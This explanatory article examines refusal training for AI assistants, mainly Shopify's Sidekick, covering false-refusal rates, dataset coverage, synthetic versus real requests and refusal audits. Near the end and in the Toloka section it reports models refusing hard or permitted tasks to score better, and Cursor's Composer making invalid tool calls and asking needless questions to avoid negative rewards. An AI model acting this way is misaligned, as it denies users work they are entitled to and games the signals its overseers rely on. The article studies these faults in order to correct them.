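OpenAI tested safe completions against refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using models that were otherwise trained alike. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Outside reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion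 model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The helpfulness scale favours the new method, because a hard refusal automatically gets the lowest mark and any refusal with useful advice gets a higher one. The outside reviewers didn't use that scale, so their preference is better evidence. But all the results come from OpenAI, and none of these figures is a false-refusal rate.

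The approach works less well for capability refusals. A partial answer to "customers who are doctors" might list everyone with "Dr" in their name, which would mislead a merchant unless the assistant explained what the list was. Shopify recommends an honest refusal, ideally with a suggestion of what to try instead, so the planner can continue the conversation.

### Why real frequencies matter

Even a low false-refusal rate can produce many false refusals when most requests are answerable. If impossible requests make up a share π of the total, *R* is refusal recall and *F* is the false-refusal rate, the share of refusals that are justified is

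π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

If Shopify's 86.3% is *R* and its 4.6% is *F*, a reading that its post doesn't spell out, the results for 10,000 requests would be:

| Share of requests that are impossible | Correct refusals | False refusals | Refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4,315 | 230 | 95% |
| **20%** | 1,726 | 368 | 82% |
| **5%** | 432 | 437 | 50% |
| **1%** | 86 | 455 | 16% |

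On a balanced test, about 95% of the model's refusals are justified. If only 5% of real requests were impossible, about half of the same model's refusals would be justified. The 5% is only an illustration, because Shopify doesn't report the real share. The 4.6% might instead be the share of refusals that were wrong. On a balanced test, that would imply a false-refusal rate of about 4.2%, and 52% of refusals would be justified in the 5% case, so the conclusion barely changes.

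Better recall would hardly help. Even if the model refused every impossible request, the share of refusals that are justified would rise only to 53% in the 5% case. For 90% of refusals to be justified at the current recall, the false-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. Youden's *J* would be 0.817 in every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

Such a model may still be an improvement. In the 5% case, it prevents 432 bad answers and refuses 437 requests that it should have carried out. If a bad answer and a false refusal were equally harmful, the benefit and harm would roughly cancel out. Some of the 437 requests would have received wrong answers anyway, which reduces the loss. If a made-up answer is the worst outcome, as Shopify says, the refusals are worth having.

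After launch, a developer can measure the share of justified refusals with fairly little work. False refusals are clearly visible in the raw log, unlike refusals that the model never gave. In the 5% case, the log would contain about 870 refusals per 10,000 requests, and a reviewer could get a good estimate by reading 200 of them. The false ones could then become contrast examples or the rejected responses in preference pairs.

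Unnecessary refusals were one of the two main faults that Toloka, Shopify's labelling contractor, found in the skills of Shopify's assistant. The other was choosing the wrong tool. In one conversation, the assistant had already broken down transactions by both location and payment type. When the merchant asked it to go further, it declined and told the merchant to choose either location or payment type.

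Toloka gives no figures for how often this happened and doesn't attribute it to the refusal data. Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. *How Shopify Built Sidekick*, an account in the newsletter The AI Engineer, reports that a model sometimes refused hard tasks during reinforcement learning because a polished refusal scored better than a wrong answer.

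## Covering the requests that users really make

A refusal dataset can have correct labels and a sensible balance and still leave out much of what users ask for. Its coverage is how fully it represents the range of real requests that call for a refusal. For good coverage, the dataset needs examples of every reason for refusing, worded the way users word their requests, and the developer needs to know how common each reason is.

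A dataset can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 requests that ask for customers by occupation, all in complete sentences. The model would learn that reason for refusing well, but it might not recognise "drs in ontario", and it would learn nothing about requests that mention customers' pets. The developer also wouldn't know whether merchants ask about occupations every day or once a year, and so couldn't predict how many of the model's refusals would be justified.

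### Why designers miss reasons

People who list reasons for refusing can include only the ones they think of, and a language model that writes requests from the list adds new wording but few new reasons. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating test questions from a collection of documents, sets explicit coverage targets and creates four kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, a false premise, too little detail or an ambiguous meaning. Such targets ensure that the data include every reason on the list, but they can't supply the ones missing from it.

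Real requests can be hard to anticipate. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Shopify's paper on the pipeline that relabelled its log, describes a merchant who wanted a list of people who had visited the shop several times without buying anything. The customer-list skill can't produce this list alone, but another skill can tag the repeat visitors first. A designer who looked for impossible requests by checking which fields the database lacks would probably miss this request.

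Another merchant asked for men between 30 and 50. The skill has no filters for gender or age because of privacy rules, so the older model searched the shop's customer tags for the word "male". The paper labels this request "missing capability" even though the gap comes from a rule, so Shopify's labels can't show how often privacy rules are the reason for a refusal.

A pipeline can also lose reasons for refusal that users' requests did supply. Shopify turns a logged request into a refusal example only if all four judges agree, and acknowledges that this loses "some coverage". The loss falls mostly on borderline requests. Suppose half of the impossible requests are clear and half are borderline, and each judge independently recognises 98% of the clear ones and 70% of the borderline ones. All four recognise 0.98⁴ = 92% of the clear requests but only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the borderline ones, so borderline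 requests fall from half of the impossible requests to about a fifth of the refusal examples. Whether the pipeline drops a disputed request or keeps its original answer, the training data contains no refusal for it.

The loss was fairly small on the 1,202 seed requests. The panel found 89.8% of the refusals, and 96.2% of the requests it flagged were real refusals. But Xie and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judges' instructions using the same requests, so the panel probably does worse on new ones.

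### When a benchmark misses real use

Another part of Sidekick shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. Merchants use Shopify Flow to automate routine jobs, and Sidekick can build these workflows from plain English. When Shopify started training its own model for this, the feature had no users, so there were no conversations to learn from. Engineers took workflows that merchants had built by hand and had a language model write a request that could have led to each one.

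The trained model did as well on 300 hand-written test examples as an assistant that relied on prompting alone. But when Shopify gave the trained model 1% of real traffic, merchants activated its workflows 35% less often than the prompted assistant's.

The test covered what Shopify expected merchants to ask. In practice, merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, configure emails and connect other companies' software, and some only had questions about Flow. Email workflows accounted for 25% of the failures, and the synthetic data had no examples of editing. Shopify says it closed the gap in two weeks by finding the weak categories and adding data for them.

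Shopify calls the activation rate noisy because it depends on merchants' behaviour as well as the model's quality, and Shopify doesn't say how many requests the 1% contained. Still, the missing types of request are a plausible explanation for the drop.

This case concerns training data in general, but its method can't produce impossible requests for a refusal dataset. Each request is written to match a finished workflow, so it always has an answer.

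### How synthetic requests differ from real ones

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares two sets of questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered.

| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| **Average length** | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
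| **About class schedules** | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| **About the academic calendar** | none | 7.5% |
| **No single fixed page with the answer** | 0% | 49% |

The 157 questions in the last row matter most for refusals. They needed live data or the student's personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. Some call for a clarifying question, and others could be answered if the chatbot were connected to the live timetable. But the generated set had no questions like these, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot would decline when it should.

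Generating more questions would have helped little. A random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories that the full set reached, and the rest mainly covered more documents. The study used only one generator, at its default settings, and students may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. These limits don't easily explain the missing calendar questions, though, because students needed the calendar page more often than any other.

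Shortening generated requests doesn't make them realistic either. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system, which declines to answer when its search finds no documents. It compared 1,000 real queries with three generated sets, one of which a language model had rewritten as short keyword phrases. It also tested a search that uses a language model to draft a hypothetical answer and then looks for similar text. Compared with a basic search, this increased the share of queries for which documents were found by 14.2 percentage points for the real queries, but by 32.9 points for the generated keyword phrases.

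Judging by the generated queries, more than 90% of requests needed help from a language model before the search, but only 27.8% of the real ones did. The synthetic data made the basic system look worse than it was, whereas Shopify's benchmark made its model look better. A developer therefore can't correct for synthetic data by assuming that real results will always be a little lower.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter than synthetic ones, but it compared only 51 real queries with 31 synthetic ones.

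A language model can also play the user throughout a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. The simulators made the tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. A simulated merchant would probably not complain about a false refusal.

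*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so relying on them could hide failures that affect some users more than others.

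Real users also differ from each other, so *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) matches each real conversation with another real user's conversation about a similar goal. The difference between the two is a baseline for judging how far a simulator is from real behaviour. A developer could use the same kind of baseline for synthetic refusal requests.

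### Measuring coverage

The most direct way to measure coverage is to label a random sample of real requests. People mark whether the assistant should refuse each request and why, and the developer calculates the share of impossible requests whose reason for refusal appears in the training data. The sample also shows how common each reason is.

The sample has to come from all requests, not just the failures. Searching the failures is a quick way to find new reasons to refuse, but it gives the wrong frequencies because impossible requests are much more common there.

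Published frequencies can be hard to interpret too. Xie and colleagues report that 23.8% of customer-list requests call for a refusal, compared with fewer than 2% of analytics requests. They count clarifying questions and hand-overs as refusals, so the share of refusals in the sense used here is lower. The 23.8% figure also seems to come from their test set, which has 476 such cases among 2,000 customer-list requests, and they don't explain how they chose that set.

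A developer with no users yet can collect requests from the people who will use the product. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100. That is enough to reveal common problems, but a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing a type of request that makes up 1% of traffic.

#### The Good-Turing estimate

Even a large sample will lack some reasons. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the reasons that occur only once to estimate how much is missing. If a sample has *N* impossible requests, and *N*₁ reasons occur exactly once, the estimated share of future impossible requests with an unseen reason is

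*N*₁ / *N*.

Suppose people sort 400 impossible requests by reason and find 32 reasons that occur exactly once. About 32 / 400 = 8% of future impossible requests will have a reason that isn't in the sample. We can estimate this by treating each request in turn as a new one. For 32 of the 400, the reason doesn't appear among the other 399. If 6% of all requests are impossible, the unseen reasons account for about 48 of every 10,000 requests.

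The estimate has a margin of error. If *N*₂ reasons occur exactly twice, its standard error is approximately

√(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂ − *N*₁²/*N*) / *N*.

With 15 reasons that occur twice, this is about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 12%.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the requests. If they used Shopify's four broad labels, each label would probably occur many times and the estimate would be zero, even though merchants would still ask for data that the model had never learned to refuse. For training, it is useful to treat two requests as having different reasons if an example of one is unlikely to teach the model to refuse the other.

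The sample should also contain only one request per merchant. If one merchant asks for dog owners twice, the reason counts twice instead of once, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate holds only if future requests resemble past ones, so it can't predict what merchants will ask for after Shopify launches a new product.

#### Results by category and tests on new reasons

Overall refusal recall can hide a category that the model handles badly. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) notes that models on *AbstentionBench* had the lowest recall on underspecified and subjective questions. Its own method, which has the model consider a question from several angles, raised abstention accuracy by 7 to 26 percentage points on questions with missing context, but by only 6 to 9 on questions whose answer is unknown. Each category needs enough examples to measure its recall, because 8 correct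 refusals out of 10 are consistent with a true recall from about 50% to 94%.

To learn how the model will handle requests that are impossible for reasons it hasn't seen, the developer can leave a whole category of reasons out of training and test on it. Suppose the model refuses 90% of impossible requests with familiar reasons and 40% of those in the omitted category. If 8% of future impossible requests have an unseen reason, overall recall should be about 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 40% = 86%.

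Published tests suggest that refusals carry over unevenly to new categories. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) used a model's internal activations on reading-comprehension questions to build detectors for unanswerable questions. The detectors had F1 scores of 71% to 79% on questions that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus, but 59% to 62% on real forum questions with false premises. This gap doesn't measure precisely how much harder the forum questions were, because F1 also depends on the share of unanswerable questions, which may differ between the two datasets.

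*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain from answering questions about time and found that the ability was hard to transfer to other subjects. Training an assistant to refuse when information about an occupation is missing therefore may not teach it to refuse when information about a pet is missing.

These tests work only if the category is new to the model. *AbstentionBench* includes questions from CoCoNot, but Tülu was trained on other CoCoNot examples. High scores for Tülu on those questions could therefore reflect familiarity with the dataset.

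### What the log hides once the model refuses

Once a model learns to refuse, its refusals change what later logs contain. Shopify uses each improved model's traffic as the next training sample. When the assistant answers, Shopify can check the query and the merchant can complain about the list. A refusal produces no query, so a false refusal looks much like a correct one. This is another case of selective labels, but here the outcomes are missing for the requests the model refused. A reviewer can easily find the refusals but has to work out which of those requests the shop could have fulfilled.

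A success filter can then remove the refusals. Shopify retrains its workflow assistant each week on conversations in which the merchant activated the workflow and Shopify's judge gave a high score. A refusal leaves no workflow to activate, so this rule would exclude both correct and false refusals. Excluding a false refusal would also remove a request that should have become an example of a good answer.

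*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a simple lending example to show how badly this kind of retraining can go wrong. In the example, 90% of applicants have *x* = −1 and the other 10% have *x* = 1. All of them would repay a loan, but the lender observes repayment only from those it accepts. Its model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to a maximum *B*. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−θ*x*)), and the lender accepts an applicant if θ*x* is at least 0.

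If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the average loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit, would be

0.9 log(1 + *e*^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + *e*^(−θ)).

This rises with θ throughout the allowed range, so the best value is 0. But a lender that starts with any θ above 0 accepts only the applicants with *x* = 1. The loss on their records is

log(1 + *e*^(−θ)),

which falls as θ rises, so retraining chooses *B*, the opposite extreme. The new model accepts the same applicants as before, so later rounds of retraining won't correct it.

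The effect is easy to see if *B* is 3:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted repayment when *x* = −1** | 50% | 5% |
| **Predicted repayment when *x* = 1** | 50% | 95% |
| **Average loss, all applicants** | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| **Average loss, applicants with *x* = 1 only** | 0.69 | 0.05 |

After retraining, the loss appears to be almost eliminated, but the true loss has roughly quadrupled. Similarly, an assistant could do well on the requests it answers while becoming more confident in its false refusals.

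The example is deliberately extreme. Its model can raise the prediction for one type of applicant only by lowering the prediction for the other, and θ can't be negative. A language model is much more flexible, so the result proves that the problem can occur, but we can't infer from it how often it will.

Valdrighi and colleagues ran a more realistic lending simulation. A model trained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the full-data solution than one trained with their method, and reusing records from earlier models barely helped. Their method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If the probability of repaying changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and an accepted applicant repays with probability α, then a rejected applicant at distance *d* from them must have a probability between α − *Ld* and α + *Ld*. The method then trains the model to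 minimize a pessimistic estimate of the loss within those limits.

A developer could use the same idea to choose which refusals to review, starting with those that closely resemble requests the assistant answered correctly. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, though, because the assistant can answer a request for "customers living in Toronto" but not one for "customers born in Toronto".

### Auditing refusals and trying again

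Human review is the most reliable way to find false refusals of requests that depend on missing data. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues had outside experts check 2,000 random production requests to Shopify's customer-list and analytics skills. Two experts labelled each request, and a third settled disagreements. The new model's overall accuracy was 93%. When it refused, it was right 93% of the time, but it refused only 70% of the requests it should have.

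These three figures are enough to estimate the rest. Let π be the share of requests that the model should refuse. It misses 0.30π and falsely refuses 0.70π × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.05π. Together these errors make up 7% of all requests, so π is about 20%. For the 2,000 requests, that gives approximately:

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Should refuse** | 278 | 119 |
| **Should not refuse** | 21 | 1,582 |

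The false-refusal rate is therefore only about 1.3%. The model's main fault was answering requests it should have refused, which it did 119 times, compared with 21 false refusals. Reviewing only the refusals would have found none of those 119, so an audit should also include answered requests. Shopify had earlier reported a refusal accuracy of 86.3% from a manual check. If that figure was recall, the model in this audit did considerably worse on a random sample of real requests, although the two checks may have used different versions of the model.

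Reviewing every refusal would be slow, so a developer could first have a stronger model attempt the refused requests. Shopify already does something similar with low-scoring answers. According to Toloka, the judge tries to repair them, and only those that still fail go to human reviewers. If a stronger model can write a correct query for a refused request, the refusal was probably unnecessary, and the merchant can have the list immediately.

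The Danish encyclopedia provides some evidence for making the second attempt only when the first one fails. Hussain and Nielbo's basic search found nothing for 27.8% of real queries. A second method, which adds related terms to the query, found documents for about 44% of those. Trying the basic search first gave better answers than using the most computationally demanding search every time, and reduced the average response time by 31.8%. Classifiers that saw only the query couldn't reliably predict which queries needed the second method, because that depended on what the encyclopedia contained.

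Checking only refusals also costs much less than checking everything. Xie and colleagues estimate that running one inexpensive judge on 10 million requests would cost $90,000. In the audit, the model refused about 15% of requests, so judging only the refusals would cost about $13,500. A strong model that writes complete answers would cost more per request.

The stronger model can make the same mistakes as the first. If it answers "customers who are doctors" with a query that returns an empty list, the first model was right to refuse. Someone should check the new query against the data that Shopify stores before treating the refusal as a mistake.

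The developer could also let the assistant attempt a small random share of the requests it would normally refuse. If it attempts 1% of them, each result represents 100 similar requests, so the log again contains some evidence about every kind of refusal. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly use a small group of randomly accepted applicants to estimate how quickly repayment chances change between applicants.

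Random attempts are most useful for abstentions, because only an attempt can show whether the current model gets a question right. When the assistant refuses because data is missing, an expert can usually judge the refusal without an attempt. The assistant shouldn't attempt requests that a policy forbids, and should attempt others only when a wrong answer would do no harm. For example, it could run a customer query in the background and send the result to a reviewer instead of the merchant.

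### Learning from users' reactions

Toloka reviews user conversations that still score low after the judge attempts a repair, as well as those that merchants marked with a thumbs-down. It also watches for sudden rises in complaints after a skill changes.

The two streams can catch different mistakes. If the judge wrongly classifies a request as impossible, it will give a false refusal a good score, but the merchant may still complain. A merchant who receives an empty list of doctors may not realize anything is wrong, while a good judge could detect the error. Merchants may also complain about correct refusals, so reviewers have to check whether the request was possible. Neither stream is a random sample, so neither can show how common false refusals are.

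Retries can be more informative than complaints. If a merchant rephrases a refused request and the assistant then produces the right list, the first refusal was probably unnecessary. The original wording and the query that worked could together become a training example, but a reviewer would need to check that the merchant hadn't switched to an easier request.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

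0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. This is the earlier abstention reward with *c* set to 0.25 and then subtracted from every outcome.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The suggestions that the new model left out seem to have been mostly unwanted.

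When the model shows no suggestion, Cursor can't see whether the programmer would have accepted one. The training method partly addresses this by randomly varying the model's behaviour, so that it sometimes makes suggestions it would usually withhold. The method also needs reactions to the current model rather than an old log, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect new data. A shop's AI assistant with far less traffic would need much longer.

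Training on reactions can also teach a model to avoid being judged. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how this happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

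Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. An assistant trained on merchants' complaints could similarly learn to refuse difficult requests if refusals drew fewer complaints than wrong lists. The developer should therefore monitor the refusal rate after each update and penalise the false refusals that reviewers find.
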